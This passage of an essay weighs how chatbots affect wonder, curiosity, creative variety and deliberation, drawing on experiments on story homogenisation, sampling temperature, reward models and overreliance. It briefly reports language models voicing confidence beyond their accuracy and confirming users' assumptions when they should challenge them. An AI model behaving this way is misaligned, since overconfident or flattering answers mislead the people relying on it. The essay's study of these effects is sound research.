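These benefits are instrumental, and a person might get them some other way. The case for wonder's final value rests on the idea that some things merit wonder, so a person who looks at the night sky and feels nothing has missed something, even if no harm comes of it. Fontenelle's marquise was shaken when she grasped the size of the universe, and she did not enjoy it. If we think she was still better off for the experience, then the value of her wonder cannot lie in pleasure alone. A hedonist will deny that she was better off, unless the shock led to pleasure later.

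### Objections

People can wonder at falsehoods, and they can't tell from the feeling alone that they are doing so. Aristotle noticed that myths consist of wonders. AdamSmithWorks' *A Modern Scientist Considers Smith's History of Astronomy* explains that Smith judges a scientific theory by whether it makes our minds comfortable with what we observe, rather than by whether it predicts well. If so, the relief that follows wonder isn't evidence of truth either.

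Showmen and rulers can exploit the same weakness. Anyone with enough money can build something vast, and a crowd that feels small in front of a palace may become more obedient rather than more curious. Descartes described a milder failure, "blind curiosity", in which people seek out rarities to wonder at them but never learn anything about them. Eventually trifles hold their attention as easily as things worth investigating. He thought too much wonder was far more common than too little.

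His remedy, which is to acquire wide knowledge and examine what seems strange, answers much of this. Someone who walks round the object, asks who made it and checks whether it is what it appears to be will often discover the fraud. Wonder is therefore safest with curiosity, because wonder keeps people's attention on the object while curiosity leads them to ask questions that have answers. This does not protect people who cannot check, or whose rulers punish them for asking.

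A separate objection is that some good lives contain little wonder. A nurse may be kind, skilled and happy, love her family, and almost never feel wonder. Descartes himself says that once we have some scientific knowledge, we should try to free ourselves from the inclination to wonder, since we can choose to pay attention whenever a subject deserves it. Raga-Rosaleny (2021), in *Una ciencia admirable*, notes that this advice applies to the pursuit of knowledge but not, for example, to the contemplation of God.

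The nurse's example shows that wonder is not necessary for a good life, which a defender can accept. Friendship, music and physical skill are good too, and people live well without one or another of them. But the example does mean that a designer has no reason to maximise wonder. A service that tried to produce as much astonishment per hour as possible would serve blind curiosity. It would be enough for a designer not to take wonder away from people who would otherwise have had it.

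### A fabricated discovery and a real machine

Suppose a woman reads a story, with photographs, about divers finding a lake under the Antarctic ice where animals communicate by changing colour. She thinks about it for a week, reads a book on cephalopods and tells her daughter. She never finds out that a program made up the story and the pictures to attract clicks. Her neighbour spends the same week absorbed in a similar report that happens to be true.

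The two women feel the same, and by any definition based only on their state of mind, both experience wonder. Most people would still rather be the neighbour, because what she admires exists, whereas the first woman has been admiring a lure. If the value of wonder depends on outside facts, as the value of Lincoln's pen does, then wonder has final value only if its object is roughly what the person takes it to be. Some of the instrumental value remains despite the fraud, since both women learned some real biology from the book.

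The condition should not be too strict. Seventeenth-century readers enjoyed stories about voyages to the moon, including one in which the hero straps bottles of dew to his body, and they lost nothing because they knew the stories were invented. Honest mistakes can have value too. The book that gave Malebranche palpitations was Descartes's account of human physiology. Descartes believed that fine particles he called animal spirits produced the passions by moving a small gland in the brain. He was wrong, but he was trying to describe a real body, and readers could check his account and correct it. A reader who is told about the fake lake has nothing to correct except her belief that it exists. If she finds out, the deception also harms other people, because she may be indifferent to the next true discovery.

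People can also be awed by the machine itself, like a man who asks a chatbot to explain a contract and is amazed to get a clear answer in four seconds. The object of his awe is real, and exceptional ability is on Keltner and Haidt's list. Huffington (2026), in *Awe in the Age of AI*, grants AI its "amazing capacity" but thinks that awe generated by humans has an irreplaceable value. One reason to agree might be that we know roughly how much work it takes a person to become a great violinist, and our awe includes that effort. Even so, awe at a machine isn't automatically a mistake, since people have long felt it at bridges and rockets.

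The man's awe becomes a problem if he mistakes fluency for reliability. Desvaux and colleagues report that language models, the systems behind chatbots, often express a confidence that does not match their accuracy. If he is so impressed that he signs the contract without checking it, he is like Descartes's astonished man, who sees only the side of a thing that first faced him. If he instead wonders how a program trained on text can do this, and starts reading about it, his awe has done him some good. The company that sells the chatbot has a stronger interest in his awe than in his reading.

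### What automation does to both

Desvaux and colleagues give the fullest account of how language models might affect curiosity. Their argument is based on metacognition, the ability to monitor and direct one's own thinking. People have to notice a gap in their knowledge before they can be curious about it. A pupil who receives a confident, complete-looking answer may feel that she has mastered the topic and has nothing left to ask. Models also tend to confirm assumptions in a user's question when they should challenge them. Answers that are too long or pitched at the wrong level can use up the effort the pupil needs to plan her own search, and unpredictable answers can make her feel that the inquiry is no longer hers.

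The supporting findings are suggestive. In preliminary results, 13- and 14-year-olds who had high confidence in language models often accepted the first answer without evaluating it. This is a correlation, so these pupils may have been less inquisitive to begin with. In other research, students who used language models reported less mental effort but produced poorer analysis, and students often felt less in control after working with AI help. None of these findings directly measures whether people become less curious over time.

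The same review describes uses that might help, such as systems researchers have built to give hints, ask follow-up questions, or point out something the pupil probably does not know. Specialists used to write these cues by hand, and the review reports that cues from a language model worked as well. However, classroom programmes that try to raise curiosity have had mixed results, and struggling pupils often respond differently from the rest. Desvaux and colleagues admit that much of their analysis extrapolates from research on search engines and mental effort, and they say the most urgent need is for controlled studies of how language models affect curiosity. A good trial would randomly assign pupils to an ordinary chatbot, a hint-giving chatbot or a library, then remove all three and record what questions the pupils asked a month later.

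The sources on wonder are mostly opinion. An essay on AI and disenchantment from the John Templeton Foundation starts from Max Weber's complaint that scientific explanation had taken the magic out of the world, and suggests that generative AI speeds this up by giving everyone instant answers. It cites an analysis of more than 13,000 ChatGPT sessions in which users sent an average of 1.7 messages per conversation. This could mean that the answers cut inquiry short, but it could also mean that people had small questions or continued their inquiry elsewhere, such as in a book.

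Gill-Simmen (2025), in *Where did the wonder go*, takes a more hopeful view. She teaches marketing and describes students who ask ChatGPT for a poem about climate change in the voice of Virginia Woolf, then discuss how well it imitates her and where it fails. She thinks AI can jolt people out of habitual ways of thinking if teachers use it to raise questions, though she adds that the research is mixed and that unguided use can encourage shortcuts. The Templeton essay partly supports her view, suggesting that AI might itself provide some of the mystery people lack.

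These views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different ways of using the same tool. If wonder can survive an explanation, the danger of a fast one is losing the time for guessing and asking more questions. Desvaux and colleagues describe a teacher who puts an ice cube on a plate and asks what will happen if it stays there all morning. The children guess that it will melt or disappear, and then others ask what salt would do and whether sugar melts. A chatbot could have correctly told them at the start that the ice would melt, but then they might never have asked about salt or sugar.

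A machine does not have to withhold what it knows to leave such room, because much is still unknown and an accurate answer would include that. During a drive, the Templeton essayist's seven-year-old daughter asked what the first word ever spoken on Earth was, and her father said he didn't know. A chatbot could truthfully give the same reply, and she could keep thinking about the question for the rest of the drive.

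## Creativity and the variety of what people make

The girl who asked about the first word ever spoken might write a story about it, or she might ask a chatbot to write one. Researchers usually score creativity by how new and worthwhile the result is. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) rates short stories for novelty and for usefulness, which includes how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The chatbot's story could easily score higher than the girl's on both, but the scores don't measure whatever she gets from writing her own.

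### The song and the songwriter

*Challenging Utopia*, an undergraduate thesis (Sharpe, 2023), distinguishes two kinds of value a task can have. A task has product value if its outcome is valuable to someone, and process value if the person doing it values the activity itself, whatever the outcome. Building a sandcastle has only process value, because the tide washes the castle away. Taking out the rubbish usually has only product value, and cooking can have both. Sharpe argues that if every home had a machine that produced any dish on request, cooking well would become a hobby instead of an asset.

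The economist Edmund Phelps thinks much of the worth of innovation is process value, the value of the experience of innovating. *The Impossibility of Automating Economic Flourishing* (Statler, Pietinalho and Luoma, 2025), an essay for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, builds on his view that people live more fully when they explore the unknown and make new things. The essay includes workers who try new methods, investors who act on a hunch and customers who buy a product before anyone knows what it is worth. If programs made the discoveries and people followed their instructions, a society could get richer and still lose this experience.

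The essay also claims that AI cannot produce anything truly new because it learns from past data. The argument about experience doesn't need that claim, and it matters more if the claim is false, since a machine that could not innovate would be little threat to people who can. A better objection to that argument is that most jobs offer few chances to explore, so many people have little of this experience to lose.

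If a program wrote songs that were better in every way a listener can hear, a woman who had written songs for twenty years could still sit down at the piano and write her own. She would really be writing them, unlike someone in Nozick's experience machine. Listeners would gain, but she might lose her income. That loss is serious, and money could make up for it, but not for losing the knowledge that somebody needed what she made. Part of the pleasure of writing for a singer who has no song is knowing that the singer needs one. Sharpe cites the philosopher John Danaher, who worries that automation will sever the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. If he is right, some process value depends on product value, and a society that hands product value to machines cannot keep all of its process value.

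People often point out that chess and running still attract many players and spectators, although computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s and a moped can beat any marathon runner. This shows that people can love, and admire in others, something that machines do better. But chess and racing are contests between people, and their rules exclude machines. Songs also differ from checkmates in that people need them for other purposes, as a director does for a film. Songwriting could become more like chess if audiences cared enough that a person wrote the song. A father's song for his daughter's birthday is already safe from replacement because it matters that he wrote it. A writer of advertising jingles has much less protection, because the client only wants the jingle.

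### Better stories, more alike

Even people who care only about products have a reason to worry. Suppose ten people each write a story for an anthology. Without help, they would have ten different ideas, which readers would score at 5 out of 10 on average. A chatbot offers all of them the same idea about a lighthouse keeper, which would score 7. If readers judge each story separately, each writer does better by accepting the idea, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten accept it, the anthology contains better stories that are all about a lighthouse keeper. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that benefit each person leave the group worse off.

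In their experiment, 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. The writers were randomly assigned to three groups: 95 wrote alone, 100 could ask GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, for one three-sentence idea, and 98 could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had help. Compared with writing alone, access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4% and usefulness ratings by 3.7%. Access to five raised them by 8.1% and 9.0%. Writers who scored low on a test of naming ten words as different from one another as possible gained the most, while those with the highest scores gained little. Writers with access to AI did not rate their own stories higher than writers without it did.

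Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to measure how alike the stories were. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar content and style have embeddings that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when the texts are unrelated. On a scale from 0 to 100, one AI idea brought a story 0.87 points closer to the average of the other stories in its group, and five ideas brought it 0.72 points closer, only slightly less. The scores of the unaided stories spanned just 8.1 points, so these shifts are about 11% and 9% of that range.

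Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. They report effects as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. People working with AI were more creative than people working alone by 0.27, a small effect that becomes statistically indistinguishable from zero when certain studies are left out. The variety of their ideas was lower by 0.86, a large effect, but this estimate rests on far fewer experiments than the one for creativity. It comes from six experiments in four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's, and dropping an outlier reduces it to 0.66.

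The gap can be wider when AI supplies the ideas alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compares human ideas with ideas from the older models GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were less varied in all five, by between 0.38 and 5.54 on a nearly identical scale. This wide range suggests that the task and the prompting method matter a great deal.

### When writers can argue with the machine

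People rarely use a chatbot just to get a three-sentence idea. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, ran trials in which half the participants could talk to an assistant as much as they liked. In one, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote sales pitches for a camera. Half of those with the assistant, and half of those without it, could earn a bonus for originality, and the rest could earn one for technical quality.

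Most people who had the assistant asked it for at least one complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and several of the stories began with someone waking up. The writers then changed them considerably. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts. Even so, the finished texts were significantly more alike than unaided writing in 19 of 28 tests.

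Rewarding originality recovered some of the lost variety. Among people with the assistant, it made the camera pitches significantly more varied on six of seven embedding measures, though still less varied than pitches by people writing alone. The stories mostly became more varied too, but chance could explain the difference. Most of the recovery seems to have come from people's own editing. Story writers who wanted the originality bonus spent up to 50% longer composing their prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Texts written for the originality reward also scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

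Variety did not narrow in every comparison. In the finished short stories, the difference in word choice had almost disappeared, though plots and style remained more alike. Story writers who kept little of the AI's text were about as varied as those without AI. But these writers chose how much to keep and may have had stronger ideas from the start, so the result doesn't show that light use of the assistant would work as well for everyone. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its text.

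*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, a field study of people who make images, is more encouraging. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an image program with openly available code, creators who used AI contributed more novel ideas than those who didn't. A small group had supplied most of the new ideas with Midjourney, an earlier closed program, but the contributors later became more diverse. The study compares this to Go, where human players discovered new strategies after the program AlphaGo appeared. However, a count of new ideas doesn't show whether images are becoming more alike, since a few people could invent new kinds of picture while millions of others make similar ones.

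These experiments also end while participants still have access to the AI. Jo and Raghavan cite research suggesting that people may do worse on creative tasks once the help is gone, but their trials did not test this. Researchers would need to have the writer produce another story alone some weeks later to find out whether the lighthouse keeper still influenced their work.

### Rivers of time

Writers who use different chatbots may still get similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 70 language models and reports on 25 of them in detail. The researchers gave each model 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each. In 79% of cases, the answers that one model gave to one request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71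 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two models from the same Qwen family both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself".

Answers to unrelated requests have similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a length and much of their vocabulary. They looked at pairs of answers to one request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% scored above 0.8, while the comparable figure from Jiang and colleagues is 61%. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

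The same critique corrects the best-known example from the original study. Jiang and colleagues describe the time metaphors as forming two visible clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original answers by content, 90.2% mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The answers formed one dominant group and a long tail of rare metaphors, with no real second cluster. In a fresh set of 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

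Neither study compares the models with people. People have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of them might do it nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small online pilot to collect human answers, but they suspected that language models had written most of the responses. The writing trials compare people who had AI with people who did not, so they are better evidence of narrowing than the similarity of the models' answers.

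### What temperature changes

A language model's answers repeat even though the software makes a random choice at every step. The model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It scores each possible next word, and the software draws one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(score/*T*), where exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and *T* is the sampling temperature.

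If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights at *T* = 1 are *e*² = 7.39, *e* = 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each weight by the total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. At *T* = 2 the software halves the scores first, so the weights are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, and the probabilities are about 51%, 31% and 19%. At a very high temperature each word would have a probability of nearly a third, and at a temperature close to zero the first word would have a probability close to 100%. The word with the highest score remains the most likely at every temperature.

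Random sampling changes a language model's wording more readily than its ideas, because an idea often depends on one or two words to which the model gives a high probability. If a model continues "Time is a" with "river" 90% of the time and "thief" 10% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1. Doubling the temperature takes the square root of the odds, which makes them 3 to 1, so the model still chooses "river" 75% of the time. After "river", the likely next words are about water, and the model may give almost equal probabilities to "flows", "runs" and "slides". Ten such choices, with three equally likely options each, allow 59,049 different sentences that all compare time to a river.

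A much higher temperature would produce more thieves, but also more nonsense. If the chance of a senseless word rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50, the share of 100-word answers without one would fall from 90% to 13%. Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text. They tried a temperature of 2 with min-p, a method that drops words whose probability is too far below that of the most likely word. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has convincingly shown that min-p increases variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies.

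### How ratings can narrow the answers

The model's confidence about rivers comes partly from the human writing it learned from, and training on human ratings can add to it. Developers often build a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted ratings. In one standard version of this training, the ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/*β*). A smaller *β* lets the ratings change the model more.

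Training can turn a trivial difference in reward into a strong preference. Suppose a model is equally likely to produce two metaphors and people like them equally, but the reward model happens to score them 0.6 and 0.4. With *β* = 0.1, training favours the first by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, so its probability rises from 50% to 88% and the other's falls to 12%.

To check whether reward models make such mistakes, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. The models' scores agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Part of the first result is unavoidable, since any imperfect score will track small differences worse than large ones. The study also does not show that these mistakes cause the repetition, which could also arise if different developers trained their models on overlapping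 data or on text that other models produced.

### Getting variety back

Changes to training could make models more varied without requiring anything of users. Jiang and colleagues favour such changes as part of the solution for that reason, but did not test any. Rewording the request takes less work. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 15 models and twelve topics. The most effective one, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised one measure of spread from 13.8 to 44.8. This measure roughly counts the independent directions in which the embeddings vary.

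The gain in ideas was much smaller. A language model sorted the answers by their central idea. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the model could classify. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight than common ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and chance could explain that increase. The share of answers the model could not classify roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Those answers might contain the freshest ideas or just be muddled. Nobody rated the quality of the new metaphors.

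Another remedy is to give a person one part of the work. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along chains with six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. The experiment had 333 human participants and produced 427 stories. Readers rated stories from all-AI chains as more creative than those from all-human chains, but the AI stories were less varied. The researchers then had people fill a single role in an otherwise automated chain.

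Human reviewers and drafters added relatively little variety. Human revisers added much more, but readers rated the results as less creative. When a person wrote the plan, the stories gained variety that the later AI stages did not erase, and they stayed as creative as the all-AI ones. Each arrangement had only about two dozen chains, so the ranking of the roles could change in a larger trial. The ranking makes sense, though, if machines are better at varying words than ideas, because the planner supplies the idea.

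The planners also kept enjoying the task, so dividing the work this way may preserve some process value as well as variety. How much it preserves depends on which part of the work a person enjoys. It would suit a songwriter who likes inventing a song's story, but not one who likes searching for rhymes.

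## Deliberation and the effort of thinking

A person who plans a story before a machine drafts it has to decide what the story will be about. In a lot of other software, the system first proposes something and the person then approves it. The approval looks the same on the screen whether or not the person thought about it.

A person has deliberated only if she weighed the reasons for herself before approving. Suppose two women have the same throat cancer. An AI system recommends surgery to both because it offers a better chance of survival than radiotherapy, although it is more likely to damage the voice. The first woman sees the plan on a tablet, above an "Approve" button that stays grey for ten seconds. She looks out of the window until the button turns green, then presses it. The second woman has to write down what matters to her before she sees the plan. She sings in a choir, and she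 writes that she would accept some extra risk of dying to keep her voice. When she reads the plan, she asks how much extra risk radiotherapy would involve. It would add twelve percentage points, which is more than she will accept, so she approves the surgery too.

Both women waited, could have refused, and made the same choice, but only the second deliberated. She would have refused the surgery if the difference had been one point, whereas the first woman would have pressed the button anyway.

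A delay gives people room to deliberate but doesn't make them do it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click among the ways to slow users down at critical moments, but a user can make that click without thinking. Deliberation also differs from effort. Copying out the plan by hand would be hard work but wouldn't involve weighing anything, while an experienced nurse might weigh the options in seconds. Someone can hold a veto for years without considering whether to use it. Even stating reasons proves little about whether someone deliberated, since the second woman could have written "I want to get well" and approved whatever came next. But what she did write gave her something to check the plan against.

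### If the machine decides better

The three main reasons to preserve deliberation are that it improves some decisions, maintains a person's ability to decide, and makes a choice the person's own. These reasons don't hold equally well if the machine decides better than the person.

Deliberation can still lead a person to a better decision when a system's measure of "better" leaves out something she cares about, as it often does. A system could predict survival more accurately than any doctor and still have no record that the patient sings, so her deliberation supplies something the system lacks. She would lose this advantage if the system asked about her priorities and weighed them correctly.

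The ability to decide remains useful as long as people sometimes have to decide without the machine or judge whether it is any good. A patient who has never compared treatments will struggle to notice that a system has misread her case. This argument weakens as machines become more reliable and more widely available, and few people now mind that they cannot work out a square root by hand. But some skills are needed to learn others. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, point out that people who never master fractions cannot go on to algebra, even though fractions may seem like a job for a calculator.

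The argument from ownership doesn't depend on who decides better. The singer has to live with her voice afterwards, and she could reasonably want to make the choice herself even if a machine would choose slightly better. She would probably give up that wish if it greatly reduced her chance of survival, and she is unlikely to want to choose the dose of an antibiotic herself. A decision to delegate can also be a person's own. A woman who considers how little she knows about cancer, and then decides to follow her doctor's advice, has deliberated about whom to trust, which the woman looking out of the window did not do.

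### The Middlebury experiment

Deliberation is hard to observe, so most experiments measure what people learn or how well they argue. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested whether ordinary chatbots help students learn in a fixed amount of time. They randomly assigned each of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States one of three topics: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. The students had up to 35 minutes to study their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. One essay question asked which barrier to carbon capture was the most critical, and why.

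A randomly chosen group could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open on their screens. The others could use only traditional sources, such as Google and Wikipedia. Everyone then took a five-question test without help. About a week later, with no warning, they took a ten-question test and wrote another essay, again without help.

About 70% of the students with access to AI used it. On the first test, students without access answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access added 7.2 percentage points. A week later, students without access scored 50.0%, and access added 3.9 points. These gains were 0.28 and 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. If access made no difference, a gap as large as the one a week later would still appear about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting gain is only moderate. Graders also rated the AI group's essays 0.34 standard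 deviations higher in the first session and 0.24 higher in the second, when nobody had AI.

Students with access to AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this cheating accounts for about a fifth of the first gain. Neither the supervisors nor the students reported any cheating a week later.

The two groups studied for about the same length of time, but students with access to AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They also enjoyed the task somewhat more. Contractor and Reyes explain the results with a model in which AI tutoring makes each minute of reading more productive, but AI writing removes one of the student's reasons to work, because her own effort no longer improves the essay.

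To see whether the type of use mattered, a research assistant read the ChatGPT conversations and sorted the students who had used AI. "Augmentation" users, who had ChatGPT explain ideas or comment on their work, made up 61%. "Automation" users, who had it do the work for them, made up 9%, and 27% did both. On the first test, augmentation users scored 0.34 standard deviations above the group without access, and a week later they scored 0.24 above it. Automation users scored 0.29 above that group at first and 0.24 below it a week later. The automation users' first essays scored 1.50 above the group's, but the essays they wrote alone a week later scored 0.14 below.

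This comparison is much weaker than the main result. Contractor and Reyes randomly assigned access to AI, but the students chose how to use it. A student who asks ChatGPT to write about carbon capture may not care about the subject, and might have learned just as little from Wikipedia. There were also only seven automation users, and the margin of error on their later test result runs from about one standard deviation below the other group to half a standard deviation above it. The fall in their essay scores is clearer but was almost inevitable, since a detection program attributed 86% of the text in their first essays to AI.

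Experiments that randomly steer people towards one kind of use avoid this problem, and Contractor and Reyes found six of them. In four, learners steered towards using AI as a tutor did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the other two, a specially designed tutor taught no more than ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led learners to paste in questions less often but didn't raise their exam scores. These experiments are better evidence for the distinction between a tutor and a ghostwriter than the seven students are.

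The fixed study time also limits the main result. Outside a laboratory, many students use AI to finish sooner, and Contractor and Reyes do not claim that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. They cite a study of Chinese secondary students in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored just as well.

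### Evidence of harm

Liu and colleagues found that people did worse after using AI. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the second and largest, participants solved eleven fraction problems, some as hard as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). One group had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution. The researchers then took the assistant away and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71% of these, and the rest solved 77%.

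The first experiment had shown a much larger gap, 57% to 74%. But it excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and weak participants with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The second experiment instead screened people with a test taken beforehand, which is probably one reason the gap shrank. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, gave 76% and 89%.

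Liu and colleagues also counted how often people skipped a problem. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI skipped 8% of the final questions, and the others skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that chance could explain. One proposed explanation is that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel slow.

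As at Middlebury, the way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Most said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores beforehand, which makes the comparison somewhat more convincing, but people again chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may have other causes.

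These experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they don't show whether the harm fades by the next day or builds up over years. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they lost no money by skipping questions. Someone who gives up on a fraction problem under those conditions might still think hard about her own cancer treatment.

The Middlebury students were learning something new, earned lottery tickets for correct answers and mostly asked for explanations, while the people in the fractions experiments were practising a school skill next to a machine that already had the solution. This could explain why the results point in opposite directions, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

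Results from working life are mixed too. Contractor and Reyes describe a study in which programmers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar software library did substantially worse on a later test without it. In another study, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. *From Co-Design to Metacognitive Laziness* (Yunus, Gay and Lee, 2025) reports that lecturers in vocational education in Singapore found a study chatbot helpful, yet their students' results did not improve significantly and the gap between strong and weak students widened. That study compared students with earlier groups instead of assigning the chatbot at random, so it is weak evidence about what caused these results.

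### Thinking first, if there is time

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, by Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), comes closer to measuring deliberation. The 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to read documents of varying trustworthiness about chemical contamination in an invented town and write an essay defending a decision. Some could use a chatbot throughout, some only for the first third of that time, some only for the last third and some not at all. The essay scores mainly reflected how many valid arguments people made.

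| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did better if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. This change in pattern was statistically significant, but the differences within the 30-minute group were not, so the claim that early access harms people who aren't rushed is still tentative. The evidence on memory is firmer, since among people with 30 minutes, those who had the chatbot throughout remembered significantly less of the documents than those who never had it.

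People seem to notice little of this. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely varied depending on when they had the chatbot. At Middlebury, students without access guessed that AI would have raised their later test scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the measured effect. Designers therefore have reason to build in some prompts to think, since users who cannot tell when they have stopped thinking will not know when to ask for them.

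### Asking before telling

The most direct design has users answer before they see the machine's answer. Researchers call such features cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before they can continue. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compares three versions. In the first, people decide alone, then see the AI's suggestion and can revise their answer. In the second, they wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they see it only if they click a button. The researchers expected people to use the wait to form their own view, as the first cancer patient could have used her ten seconds.

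Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, review earlier work in which cognitive forcing functions reduced people's acceptance of bad advice more than explanations did. However, users often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

The benefit is not reliable either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need the help most. Asking too little of users may also achieve nothing. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found no significant gain in performance, satisfaction or trust from asking users for feedback, but showing them how confident the AI was improved their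 performance.

Asking first also takes time. In an experiment by Zhi and colleagues, the people who got the chatbot only in the last third of a 10-minute task scored lowest. A doctor in an emergency might do better to see the machine's suggestion immediately.

### Withholding the solution

A tutor can also withhold the answer and ask questions that lead the student towards it. Study modes in chatbots apply this idea by offering hints instead of solutions. Contractor and Reyes found six steering experiments, one of which tested a tutoring prompt that withheld answers. The prompt raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations.

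This kind of questioning can take much more time. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students whose tutor questioned them in this way spent 13.3 minutes on their practice problems, compared with 6.8 for students who only saw the correct answers. The researchers had expected the questions to feel burdensome, but these students found the practice less burdensome than students who received explanations did. The difference was greatest for those who had started with the lowest scores.

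In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), teachers used one chatbot that asked questions and another that gave long explanations. One participant, impatient with the questions, said, "I just want it to give me the solution." Teachers preferred the chatbot they thought had taught them more only 39% of the time, so a company that chose between the two by popularity could easily pick the less instructive one.

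Withholding an answer is also technically difficult, because developers train language models to be helpful and students press them for one. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) describes a tutor in which a separate part of the system decides at each turn how much help to allow, and a fixed check enforces the decision. The researchers still plan to measure how much withholding students will tolerate before they abandon the tutor. Abandonment is the main weakness of any study mode, since students can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot with one click. Liu and colleagues call such measures "band-aids" for that reason, although they think their results for people who asked for hints make an AI that asks questions worth testing.

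### Arguing back

Counter-arguments are useful when a person already has a view or the machine has offered a plausible one. Explanations often fail in these cases. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking them was easier than doing the task.

Ghosh and colleagues tested questions instead. They had 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing and then its draft. Before judging the draft, some had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort, but users rated the question about changing a step as more helpful. Combining the two seemed to add nothing and may have made things worse, so designers cannot assume that more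 questions produce more thought.

The chatbot in the contamination experiment may have had a similar effect on people who had already done some thinking. Among those given 30 minutes, people who worked alone and then got the chatbot at the end made about as many arguments as people who never had it (5.25 against 5.12 on average), but their essays were significantly less one-sided. Thinking alone for half an hour can make people better at defending their first idea without making them consider another.

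### Help that goes away

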